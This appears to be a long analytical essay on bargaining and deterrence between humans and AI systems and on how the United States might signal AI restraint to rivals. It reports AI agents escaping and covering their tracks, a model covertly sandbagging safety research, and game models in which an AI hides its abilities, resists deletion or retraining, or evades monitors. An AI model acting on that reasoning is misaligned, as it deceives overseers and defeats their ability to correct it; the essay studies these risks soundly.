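Current systems meet these conditions only in part. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued an aim nobody had given them and covered their tracks. Their power is harder to judge. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, published a month before the attack, the legal scholar Peter Salib and Goldstein (2026) treated existing AI systems as weak enough for people to control reliably. OpenAI's agents could not have threatened a state, but OpenAI learned of their escape from Hugging Face, so human control now looks less reliable than Salib and Goldstein assumed.

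Some experts think AI will never be a party. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, for example, holds that AI systems will stay subservient, however intelligent they become, because people set their goals. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, argues that the second party would then be whoever controls the AI. Everyone else would have to deal with those people and would depend on how much they cared about others. Governments, companies and citizens would still be suspicious of one another, as they are now. LeCun's view also holds only if developers can give AI exactly the goals they intend, and the July attack shows that they cannot yet do this every time.

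### Why a deal might fail

Goldstein starts from Fearon's puzzle. War between people and AI would destroy things both could use, so both should prefer a deal. But he argues that deals would fail more easily than between states, and that any fighting would be harder to limit.

One reason humans and an AI system might go to war is that they may disagree about who would win. The outcome is hard to predict because no such war has happened, test scores don't translate into a chance of winning, biological weapons might not affect software, and engineers understand little about how a trained system reaches its plans. Goldstein accepts that this uncertainty does not cause war if both sides share it. But he expects their estimates to differ, because AI may analyse evidence in unfamiliar ways and because many people will refuse to believe that a machine could beat them.

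Human overconfidence could prevent a peaceful settlement. Suppose the two sides dispute resources worth 100, and a war would destroy resources worth 20. If people are certain of victory, they expect 80 from war and will offer the AI no more than 20. The AI will accept this only if it puts its own chance of winning at 25% or less. At 30%, it expects 24 from war, and no deal satisfies both sides.

The point about unfamiliar reasoning applies less to today's language models, because they learn largely from human writing. Developers can also test the same model thousands of times, which no general can do with a foreign army. But the model may hide things from them, as OpenAI found when GPT-6 Astra covertly underperformed on safety research.

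Mohseni shows why even a well-meaning AI might hide its abilities. Suppose people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, but such systems are rare enough that people let an AI continue when tests find nothing. A capable AI gains 100 units of utility from continuing, and testers catch concealment 60% of the time. Hiding its abilities therefore gives the AI an expected gain of 40, and it will do so if the hiding itself reduces its utility by less than that. This holds whatever its intentions are, as long as it values continuing. Testers who catch an AI hiding its abilities therefore learn that it is capable, but not that it is hostile.

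### Growing power and missing limits

Goldstein's second argument applies the logic of preventive war. People expect AI to grow stronger, so they cannot rely on it to keep the terms it accepts today. He gives three reasons to expect fast growth: models improve predictably with more data and computing power, they sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and they can help build better models. The last reason has become much stronger now that AI does a growing share of AI research. The other two rest on tests of language models, and better test scores don't necessarily mean a matching gain in military power.

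The comparison with states fails in one important way, because people are the ones making AI stronger. Sparta could not stop Athens from growing without a fight, but a company can decide not to train its next model. Goldstein recommends limiting how fast AI improves and its use to improve AI. But companies and governments are racing one another, and each may be afraid to stop alone.

The AI deciding whether to fight may not be the one that will grow stronger. If its developer plans to replace it with a model that has different goals, its own prospects are getting worse, so the AI, rather than its developer, has a reason to act early.

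Some deals would also shift power between people and the AI. An AI that accepts an off switch gives people an advantage in every later dispute, while letting the AI improve itself shifts the advantage to the AI. Goldstein compares this to bargaining over the Golan Heights, where whoever held the high ground would be stronger in the next war.

His third argument is about why a war might spread once it has started. States often limit their wars at lines that both sides recognise without discussing them, such as a coastline or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. Thomas Schelling called these focal points. They work best when each side has something similar to lose, so that each spares the other's cities to protect its own. An AI may have no cities or civilians, and its data centres may be inside human cities.

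In Goldstein's illustration, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total one. A side that fights without limits against a restrained enemy gets 0.3, and the enemy gets nothing. This is a trust dilemma. Each side should hold back if it is more than 50% sure that the other will. That threshold is fairly low, but two sides that have never fought before may have little reason to be even that confident.

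A model that learned from human writing would at least know about the Geneva Conventions and the taboo on nuclear weapons. But knowing a limit does not guarantee respecting it, as the nuclear strikes in Payne's simulated crises showed. Goldstein suggests creating the missing similarities. People could give AI systems their own territory, such as Antarctica, or publish a "price list" that matches each human city to a computing cluster. The list would do little to deter an AI that could copy itself to another cluster.

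### A game in which both sides attack

Salib and Goldstein think current law makes conflict the default. An AI system is its developer's property, and a developer that finds its AI pursuing the wrong goals will want to retrain or delete it. The AI has a reason to resist, because it could not achieve its goals if it were deleted. The government would help the developer stop it. Each side also has a reason to aim for total victory, because a defeated opponent that survived could strike back. The table gives the humans' payoff first.

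| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans leave AI alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whether it expects the other to attack (a payoff of 1,000 instead of 0) or to stay peaceful (5,000 instead of 3,000). This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, so trust alone cannot solve it. Threatening to punish the AI does not help either, since it already expects deletion. Salib and Goldstein accept that the true game might be a trust dilemma, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case.

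A ban on deleting AI systems would bring peace only for some values of the payoffs. Suppose companies could still make an AI work for them. The AI would obey only if it got more than the 1,000 it expects from fighting back, and people would prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone only if they kept more than 3,000. Together they need more than 4,000, so there is enough to satisfy both if a one-sided victory is worth 5,000, but not if it is worth 3,999. The AI would also have reason to doubt that people would keep the ban, because they give something up by protecting the AI and could change the law later.

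Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. A contract not to attack would be useless, because a successful attack could leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small deals, such as trading a new vaccine for computing time. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, both will have gained more after 1,667 deals than the 5,000 they could have won by attacking.

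As Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, this turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, so both sides may still attack. How much trust they need depends on how much trade they expect:

| Total gain each side expects from trade | How sure it must be that the other will not attack |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 17% |

The remedy is therefore fragile when trade is only slightly better than victory, and much sturdier when trade is worth twice as much.

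Whether the remedy works also depends on how long the two sides expect to keep trading. If each deal has a 0.1% chance of being the last, they can expect about 1,000 deals, worth a total of 3,000, and attacking is worth more. Salib and Goldstein say that giving less weight to the future would generally just mean that more deals are needed. But if the two sides discount the future at a constant rate, the total value of future trade has a ceiling, which larger or more frequent deals could raise but a longer series of same-sized deals could not. The remedy should therefore work best for an AI that expects to exist for a long time, but companies regularly retire their models in favour of newer ones.

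There is some evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite a randomised trial in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. However, neither Israelis nor Palestinians were about to become vastly more productive than the other group.

People must also continue to have something to sell, and they might even if AI becomes better at every task. An AI could gain by paying people to maintain its servers while it does more valuable work, just as a surgeon who types quickly may still hire a typist. Salib and Goldstein accept that this trade would end if AI had almost unlimited time and resources, or if people used energy that the AI could put to better use.

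### How peace can leave people worse off

Most work on conflict between people and AI compares peace with war, but Mohseni compares peace with life before AI, which is a harder standard for a deal to meet. A bargain guarantees each side only what it would get if the bargaining failed. Suppose people had 100 before AI and would have 40 left after a conflict with it. An AI in a strong bargaining position could offer them 41. They would accept, but they would have lost more than half of what they had before AI.

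In Mohseni's model, people can avoid this if they have enough leverage over the AI or if it is sufficiently aligned, meaning it cares enough about their welfare. Leverage comes from the AI's dependence on human work and from the damage people can do to it. Suppose people need 10% of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI.

- If the AI would lose 20% of its output without human help, it will give up as much as 20% of the resources to keep that help. People can get the 10% they need.
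- If it would lose only 5%, it will give up no more than 5%, and people fall short.
- If people can also do damage worth 8% of its output, it will give up as much as 13%. People can again get enough, though the AI would now be better off if they did not exist.
- If its output then grows tenfold and people can do no more damage than before, that damage is worth only 0.8% of its output. The most it will give up falls to 5.8%.

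As with the surgeon's typist, people's work may still be worth something to the AI, but that may not be enough, because it has to be worth more than the land, food and energy they need. Legal rights do not remove this problem. Mohseni argues that contracts support peace only while the AI gains more from trading than from breaking the rules, and that its gains from trade disappear as it stops needing people. Enforcing the law against a far stronger AI would also require either another AI, whose own goals would then matter, or a constraint inside the first one, which is a form of alignment.

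Once people have no leverage over an AI, they depend on its alignment alone. Suppose an AI that no longer needs people must give up 10 units of its own goal for each unit of human welfare it protects. It will do this only if human welfare has at least 10/11, or 91%, of the weight in its decisions. If the AI becomes ten times as capable, it must give up 100 units for each unit of human welfare, and the required weight rises to 99%. The exact percentages depend on how one measures each goal. The required weight keeps rising only if the AI's demand for resources keeps growing relative to what people need, and Mohseni presents this growth as an assumption.

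Caring about people also puts an AI at a disadvantage against other AI systems. If aligned systems set aside 10% of their resources for people, misaligned systems that set aside nothing can grow faster. The misaligned systems will spread unless they expect to lose at least 10% of their resources in penalties. Monitors that catch half of them and confiscate 15% of their resources impose an expected penalty of only 7.5%. If the monitors come from the same population of AI systems, monitoring gets weaker as misaligned systems spread, and beyond a tipping point the misaligned systems take over.

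Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that AI will come to need people less and that people will become less able to harm it. AI might go on needing people, for instance, if new kinds of human work keep appearing. Salib and Goldstein do not claim that their remedy would restrain an AI strong enough to ignore people, so the two positions are compatible. Contracts might keep the peace for years and then stop working, so it matters how people use those years. Mohseni advises binding AI to future terms while people can still halt its development.

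### The case for giving AI more freedom

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett is more hopeful. In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), he expects the first AI agents with their own goals to be too weak to take over the world. But if they have no legal way to pursue those goals, he argues, they will have a reason to deceive people, who will have to watch them ever more closely in what he calls a "perpetual arms race of mistrust".

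Barnett's example is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. If it can own property, it can earn money and buy paperclips openly, whereas theft could lead to its deactivation. He adds that people would lose little by granting these rights if AI turned out to share their goals, because it could donate its income to them.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that this was like handing money to burglars so they would not have to sneak in. Whatever the law allows, an AI that would gain by breaking it will look for a way to do so. Suppose a secret crime would double an AI's wealth and getting caught would cost it everything. With a 40% chance of getting caught, the AI's expected wealth is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times what it has now. On average, the crime pays only if the chance of getting caught is below 50%.

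Byrnes is right that rights cannot replace detection. Property gives an AI something to lose, but that deters it from crime only if people are likely to catch it. Barnett does not deny this, since he would combine rights with some controls. He mainly disagrees about how many AI systems would find crime worthwhile, and points out that people with very different aims usually manage to live together. Byrnes thinks this is largely because almost everyone badly wants to fit in, and he does not expect powerful AI to share that desire.

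Mohseni credits Barnett with the further argument that an AI which no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. If it could get everything it wanted without taking anything from them, they would be no worse off. But an AI with open-ended goals might outbid them for land and energy without violence. People may also want to be able to correct an AI, and even one with modest goals might resist.

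Part of this disagreement is about values. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (Barnett, 2025) questions the common assumption that the main goal should be to prevent humans from losing power. Someone who shares Barnett's doubts will worry less about a peaceful future in which AI holds most of the resources.

### Inspecting and binding AI systems

Unlike governments, AI systems may be able to prove how strong they are without revealing their secret weapons. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk describes one way. Two AI systems could copy themselves and let the copies inspect each other. The copies would report only what the two sides needed for a deal, such as each side's real chance of winning, and keep the details of any weapons secret.

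They could also make a treaty binding by building a new AI whose goal was to carry it out, instead of trusting each other to keep it. If this worked, it would solve the commitment problem.

These methods may come too late, because AI systems may be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect each other or design a trustworthy successor. Even a system that could build a more transparent successor might fall dangerously behind while it did so. Some systems may also be so complex that the only way to learn how willing they are to fight is to run simulations of them that take a lot of computing power.

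A stronger ability to make commitments can cause conflict. Suppose two AI systems dispute a prize worth 100, and each irrevocably commits to fight unless it gets at least 60, before it learns what the other has done. They will fight, although both would prefer an even split. Clifton suggests that each commitment include a fallback to another round of bargaining if the demands clash. AI systems could also make more threats if their threats were more believable, so a partial improvement in their ability to commit might do more harm than good.

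Copying and inspection are better at building trust between two AI systems than between a person and an AI. A company can test copies of its model as often as it likes, but the model cannot inspect the company's leaders. The model may be unable to tell a sincere offer from another test, and the people who make the offer can later retrain it or change their minds. Better inspection would therefore help people decide whether to trust an AI, but it would give the AI little reason to trust them.

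### Whether reassuring AI makes it harder to control

AI companies already disagree about how to treat their models. In October 2026, Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that the ban covers only extreme cases and that Anthropic is highly uncertain whether its models matter morally. It also reports the view of Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. Suleyman later called protecting their welfare "very dangerous", according to *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (TechSpot, 2026). He argues that models will become very hard to control if they are taught in training that their welfare matters.

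Anthropic's ban restricts what users may do, while Suleyman's warning is about what developers teach models. A company could in principle protect its models without telling them, although later models might learn about the policy from news reports in their training data.

Suleyman's worry is plausible, because a system that cares about its own welfare may resist changes it expects to be harmful to it. But if Salib and Goldstein's argument is right, nearly any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid deletion, even if it doesn't care about its welfare. Leaving that concern out of training would then remove only one source of resistance. Barnett's argument also weakens Suleyman's, because an AI that expects bad treatment has more reason to hide what it wants.

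The ban probably does little to reassure an AI. It does not stop Anthropic from retraining or retiring a model, and Anthropic could withdraw the ban. In Salib and Goldstein's game, promises of this kind of protection are hard to believe because they benefit only the AI, whereas trade gives people their own reason to keep their promises.

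## Making restraint believable

Even if the government that leads the world in AI has no wish to destroy or subjugate anyone, its rivals cannot be sure of that, and if they are frightened enough they may attack before its AI matures. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not destroy or subjugate them, even if it gained a decisive strategic advantage. Under this strategy, which they call restraint, the United States would still build the most powerful AI it could, but would rule out using it to threaten another country's survival. They argue that governments should weigh restraint against other strategies, such as a deliberate balance of AI power between countries, but do not claim that it is the best one.

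Rivals would have little reason to believe private assurances from the United States, because it could give the same assurances whatever it intended. To be believed, it would have to give them better evidence of what it wants, or change its own situation so that it would not benefit from overriding their interests or could not do so.

### Four kinds of costly signal

A costly signal is an act that conveys intentions because a party with other intentions would lose too much by doing it. Patell and Guest use four kinds, which the political scientist Kai Quek distinguished in 2021. They differ in when the state bears the loss and whether it can avoid the loss by keeping its word.

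| Kind | When the state pays | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | The president publicly promises never to use AI against another country's sovereignty, and would lose votes and allies by doing so |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | The government pays for a large research project on making AI models obey their rules |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | The government has to keep paying for that research every year |
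| Reducible costs | Now, but it recovers the cost if it keeps its promise | The government puts valuable AI chips in another country's hands and forfeits them if it tramples anyone |

A public promise is harder for a leader to break because of audience costs, the damage leaders suffer when they break their word in public. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment by Takei (2025) which found that these costs can make assurances credible. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Other countries normally punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate in future, but a dominant United States might not need their cooperation.

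Research on making models obey their rules is also a weak signal, because governments and companies want obedient models anyway. A rival learns something only from spending beyond what they would have spent by default.

Reducible costs are the least familiar kind. Quek's example is a state that builds bomb shelters, which cost money now but reduce its losses if it fights. Patell and Guest reverse this so that the state recovers its money by not fighting. The United States could place assets in escrow with a third party, which would return them only if the United States kept its promise. If the third party returned them on a fixed date, an aggressive United States could wait for that date. Chips avoid this problem because they could stay abroad indefinitely while Americans used them remotely. A dominant United States might take the chips back by force, but it would have to strike its victim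 and the country hosting the chips at the same time, before the host could destroy them.

### When a signal tells the two types apart

The appendix to Patell and Guest's paper models a state, A, that is about to gain a decisive advantage. A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but its rival, B, does not. A can send a signal, and B then decides whether to attack. If B does not attack, A gains the advantage and chooses whether to trample B. Suppose the payoffs are as follows:

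- War now costs each side 30.
- Trampling costs B 90. It is worth 100 to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained one.
- If B does not attack and A does not trample it, both get 0.

A signal separates the two types if a restrained A sends it and an aggressive A does not. Sunk costs cannot do this, because an aggressive A would accept any cost that a restrained A would. A restrained A would give up as much as 30 to avoid a war, while an aggressive A would give up as much as 130, because it would also get the chance to dominate B. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since A bears them whether or not it dominates B.

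Tying hands works better. If A loses at least 100 by breaking its promise, even an aggressive A gains nothing by trampling B, so both types make the promise and keep it. B can therefore rely on the promise without knowing which type it faces. A penalty of 80 would fail, because an aggressive A would make the promise, wait until it was dominant and then break it for a net gain of 20. A deposit in escrow would also have to be at least 100.

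The penalty can also reveal whether A is aggressive or restrained, but only if an aggressive A would suffer from leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because it fears that B will catch up. Suppose an aggressive A would lose 40 by leaving its advantage unused, and the penalty for trampling B is 140. If it made the promise, it would lose 40 whether it kept it or broke it, so it would refuse and fight now, losing only 30. A restrained A would make the promise. In general, the penalty must be at least the value of dominance plus the loss from war, and leaving the advantage unused must hurt an aggressive state at least as much as war does. Few states are likely to prefer an immediate war to an unused advantage, so penalties will probably deter aggressive states more often than they reveal them.

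Weaker signals can still help if B is unsure what will happen. With these payoffs, B does better to wait if it thinks the chance of being trampled is below 30/90, or one in three. A rival that put the chance at 12.5%, as in the earlier example, would already hold back from war. But if B could sabotage A's project with an expected loss of only 5, it would hold back only if it put the chance below about 6%. The United States would therefore have to be much more convincing to prevent sabotage than to prevent war.

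### The prize may grow and the state may change

Patell and Guest identify two obstacles that are especially serious for AI. One, which they call the power shift problem, is that dominance may be worth more than any penalty. If AI made a country enormously rich, a deposit that looks huge today could seem trivial by the time the country had to decide whether to forfeit it. If dominance turned out to be worth 1,000 rather than 100, the deposit in the example would have to be ten times as large, and Congress would be unlikely to approve it. They suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI cannot make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. They also think reputation would keep some value, since a country might rather lead a prosperous world than rule a hostile one, but they doubt this would be enough.

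Their type shift problem is that a state's type may change, either because voters elect new leaders or because those in office become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. In the appendix, B attacks if the chance that a restrained A will turn aggressive is greater than the loss from war divided by the loss from being trampled. That threshold is again one in three. If each American election had a 10% chance of bringing an aggressive government to power, the chance that at least one of the next four would do so would be 34%. This is just over the threshold, so B would attack even if it fully trusted the current president.

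Patell and Guest apply this calculation to a promise backed by a full penalty, but it does not fit that case well. A penalty large enough to deter a state that is aggressive today would also deter one that became aggressive later, unless the prize had grown in the meantime. The calculation fits better when B's confidence rests on who is in office. Appointing officials with a record of restraint, which Patell and Guest also suggest, is therefore a fragile form of reassurance. Regular diplomacy would help a little by giving a rival fresh evidence that American officials' aims have not changed.

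### Taking the option away

A foreclosure guarantee is an action that makes it difficult or impossible for a state to dominate its rivals later, even if it wants to. This avoids the problem of finding a large enough penalty. The United States could guarantee that its AI lacked the abilities needed for domination, such as designing overwhelming new weapons, or that its AI would refuse to use those abilities, even if the government ordered it to.

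One way to make AI refuse would be to write respect for sovereignty into its model specification, the document that sets out how a developer wants a model to behave. The United States has already promised to respect other countries' sovereignty in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 joint statement with China. Developers would train their models to follow the same commitment. They would first have to decide what the commitment covers. This would be hard in the case of Taiwan because the American and Chinese governments disagree about whose sovereignty is at stake.

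Even an agreed specification would be far from a guarantee of a model's behavior. Training does not reliably make models follow their specifications, and users often get models to do things their developers forbid. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can cheaply retrain it to comply with requests it was trained to refuse. A government that wanted to use a model against a rival could therefore retrain it first.

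An AI that refused to design weapons could still make scientific discoveries that people turned into weapons. It could also help build a successor without the same limits. Patell and Guest consider a guarantee that each model would help build only successors that kept the limits. But such a guarantee would be very hard to achieve, and it could make AI more dangerous, because people would lose some of their ability to correct a model's goals and the same method could lock in bad principles as easily as good ones.

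Hardware could also enforce limits. One proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would build mechanisms into AI chips to restrict what they can run. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed active shields, which are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. For active shields to make its restraint believable, the United States would have to show that they made up most of its arsenal and that it was not secretly building ordinary weapons.

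Institutional checks make a first strike slower and harder to launch without ruling it out. Congress could require its approval for any first strike, for example, or the Pentagon could stop withholding details of AI weapons from most members of the committees that oversee it. The wording of any new law would matter. A 2014 bill defined a "significant armed conflict" partly by whether it involved members of the armed forces for more than a week, so it might not have covered a quick attack by machines. New rules could also backfire if rivals took them as a sign that the United States expects to have such weapons soon.

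| Measure | Status in early 2026 | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Model specifications | In use, but models do not follow them reliably | Signal a preference for restraint |
| Notice to Congress of covert action | Required by law, with exceptions that can last indefinitely | Slow down a secret attack |
| Wider powers for Congress over war | Bills introduced in 2014, 2021 and 2023, none enacted | Make a broken promise more costly |
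| Hardware limits on AI chips | Perhaps several years from being ready | Restrict some dangerous abilities |
| Escrow of chips or other assets | Little precedent | Penalise trampling |
| Automatic shutdown of key assets after a first strike | Speculative | Penalise trampling |
| Active shields | Speculative | Rule out a first strike, if they cover enough of the arsenal |

Some of the speculative measures have partial precedents. American nuclear weapons have locks that prevent anyone from firing them without authorisation, though these restrain individuals rather than the government. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a "snapback", under which UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted otherwise. Patell and Guest see this as a model for automatic penalties. But the United States would give up far more control by agreeing to an automatic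 shutdown than any party to the Iran agreement did, and Patell and Guest think it is very unlikely to agree to one today.

### Does restraint give too much away?

Patell and Guest answer the objection that the United States should not make concessions to its adversaries by arguing that restraint is in America's own interest, because even a war that it won would be extremely damaging. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the best chance of winning. This is a good reply if the risk of war is substantial. If Burdette and Demelash are right that a preventive war is unlikely, the argument is a stronger case for cheap measures, such as changes to model specifications, than for a huge deposit.

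A harder objection is that nobody could verify a guarantee. A rival would have to be sure that the American AI systems it knew about could not or would not help trample it, and that there were no secret ones. Patell and Guest accept that verification methods are immature, but answer that a rival does not need complete proof while it still doubts that the United States will gain a decisive advantage. The guarantee also may not have to last forever, since a rival might catch up after a few years. This reply gets weaker as AI improves, because if a decisive advantage came to look likely, a rival would want better proof just when the United States had the most to hide.

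Restraint could also invite exploitation. If the United States could bind itself, rivals might pressure it into promising much more than respect for their sovereignty. Patell and Guest suggest developing commitment methods that work only for reasonable demands, but they list this as a question for future research. An attacker might also deceive an active shield so that it stayed locked during an attack, or fake evidence of an American first strike to trigger an automatic shutdown.

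Patell and Guest suggest simpler rules to make deception harder. A weapon can detect its location more easily than it can determine who started a war, so the United States could program a missile to disable itself in a rival's airspace. But that missile could not retaliate either, so the United States could use this kind of limit only on weapons it did not need for deterrence.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

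On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He wrote that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January.

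Patell and Guest's theory is about governments, but a company made this decision. The decision is still a useful test of the theory because Chinese military researchers have treated American companies' abilities as part of American power, and a leading company publicly gave something up.

By delaying, Anthropic gave up some of its lead, whose value is hard to estimate. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. It did not withdraw any products, and Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that its current models remained available.

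Anthropic's share price is a poor measure of what the delay cost the company. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, 11 days after they began trading, which suggests that investors did not see the delay as a heavy loss. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, and that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in a securities filing in October.

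The lost weeks are a sunk cost, because Anthropic cannot get them back whatever it does next. It also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. This wait would be an installment cost if Anthropic had to repeat it for every new model. But Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presented the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so they do little to tie its hands.

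### What a foreign government could infer

A foreign government could be fairly confident that Anthropic had postponed something, because a false statement in a securities filing carries legal risk. It could not tell how much difference the postponement made. As Tech Trenches notes, nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see pretraining begin. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. This is possible, since Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October.

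Outside evaluators working at Anthropic could confirm some of the facts, and Amodei has called such evaluators the key step toward verifiable commitments to slow down. But companies still decide how much those evaluators see, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators have not received the full access companies promised.

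Even a fully confirmed delay would show little about whether the United States would trample anyone. Anthropic is using part of the time to protect its weights from theft, which also helps keep its technology from China. In the same essay, Amodei wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and backed three bills to tighten chip controls. Chinese officials had read his September essay as a plan to stay ahead, and they could easily read the delay the same way.

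Alignment work is also a mixed signal to rivals. It should reassure a rival that fears an American AI will escape and attack on its own. But it is less reassuring to a rival that fears the United States will order an AI to attack, because an AI that reliably does what its owner wants is also a better weapon.

### What a two-to-three-day effect implies

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how much delaying Anthropic's training run would slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities. The median estimate was two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

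This makes the sacrifice look much smaller than it does in Amodei's account. He called six weeks very substantial, because American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is nearly a quarter of a six-month lead, while two or three days is between 1% and 2% of it. A Chinese analyst would have to decide which figure to believe before inferring anything about Anthropic from the delay. Capability ambiguity therefore makes reassurance harder as well, because a rival that does not know what drives AI progress cannot tell how much the sender of a signal gave up.

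If Lifland's estimate is right, the delay is weak evidence of caution, because a company that cared only about its image could also accept losing three days. Anthropic may still have been sincere, since six weeks of security work may be worthwhile even if it barely slows the company's research. But the delay gives rivals almost no time to catch up, so it should not make them much less afraid.

The 14-day wait would matter more if Anthropic kept to it while AI was taking over AI research. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Each wait is only a third as long as the pretraining delay, but it slows the process by which each model helps build the next. Critics still find the wait far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing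 to pace the frontier*, imagines six more generations of Claude models after AI begins to improve itself rapidly, and calculates that the waits would add up to only 12 weeks.

Lifland would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown. If China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead. In Patell and Guest's model, an aggressive United States would also be willing to pause if this prevented an attack, so a pause alone would not prove good intentions. But a long pause would let China catch up, and China would have less to fear from a smaller American lead, whatever the United States intended. Amodei rejects a pause for a similar reason, that it would let China catch up.

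A fixed rule would be more informative than a single delay. After Anthropic slowed some of its work earlier in the autumn, the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions. Amodei now wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before any company uses a much more capable model to improve future ones. Lifland estimates the wait would delay the automation of AI research by about two months. A law would also survive a change of chief executive, which a voluntary experiment might not. But it would restrain only the companies, so a rival state would still have to judge what the American government meant to do with the AI they built.

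## Disclosure, verification and crisis channels

A government can also reassure a rival by giving it better information. It can disclose facts about its AI, let the rival verify them, or open a crisis channel through which each side explains events as they happen. These measures are part of expectation management, the deliberate effort to shape what a rival believes about the government's capabilities, intentions and likely responses.

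Disclosure and verification mostly reduce uncertainty about a state's capabilities. A count of a country's AI chips shows roughly how large a model it could train, but not what its leaders would do with it. A state's willingness to admit inspectors may also reveal a little about its intentions, because a state that planned to cheat would be less willing. Crisis channels address a narrower doubt about intentions, namely whether anyone ordered what an AI system has just done.

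### Telling a rival about one's AI

Disclosure can start without an agreement, and Chinese companies have recently begun to disclose more. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases since 2021, only 3.6% of which came with a safety report from the developer. This autumn Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included tests by outsiders, and DeepSeek hired a third party to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control.

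An American official can learn something from such reports about the models a company releases, but little about the ones it keeps to itself. The visible progress that Kreps hopes for is therefore only part of the total. Models that anyone can download are easier to judge, because a foreign government can test them itself. China releases many of its models this way and most leading American models are closed, so Washington can check Chinese models more easily than Beijing can check American ones. This may not last. Thorbecke notes that Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship model closed.

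Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du point out in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) that reporting a failure makes everyone safer but burdens the company that reports it and may show attackers where that company is vulnerable.

### Why proof of compliance can be dangerous

Arms races waste money that both sides would rather spend on something else, yet states make few agreements to stop them. Katzke and Futerman, drawing on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, explain that monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. To prove that a data centre is not training a forbidden model, its owner might have to reveal where its power comes from and what the armed forces run there, which a rival could use to plan sabotage. Hiding and dispersing AI facilities, as Mazarr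 advises, would protect them from attack but make them harder to verify.

Suppose a state that cheats on an agreement gains 30 if inspectors miss it. If they catch it, the race resumes and the state loses 20. When the chance of getting caught is *p*, the state expects to gain from cheating if 30(1 − *p*) is greater than 20*p*. Inspectors therefore need more than a 60% chance of catching a cheat to deter cheating.

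Inspections also expose an honest state's secrets. If the harm from exposure is 25*p* and the benefit of avoiding a race is 20, the state will accept inspectors only if *p* is below 80%. Any *p* between 60% and 80% works. But if the armed forces share data centres with everyone else, the harm might be 40*p*. The upper limit then falls to 50%, below the 60% minimum, so no agreement is possible even though both states would prefer one to a race.

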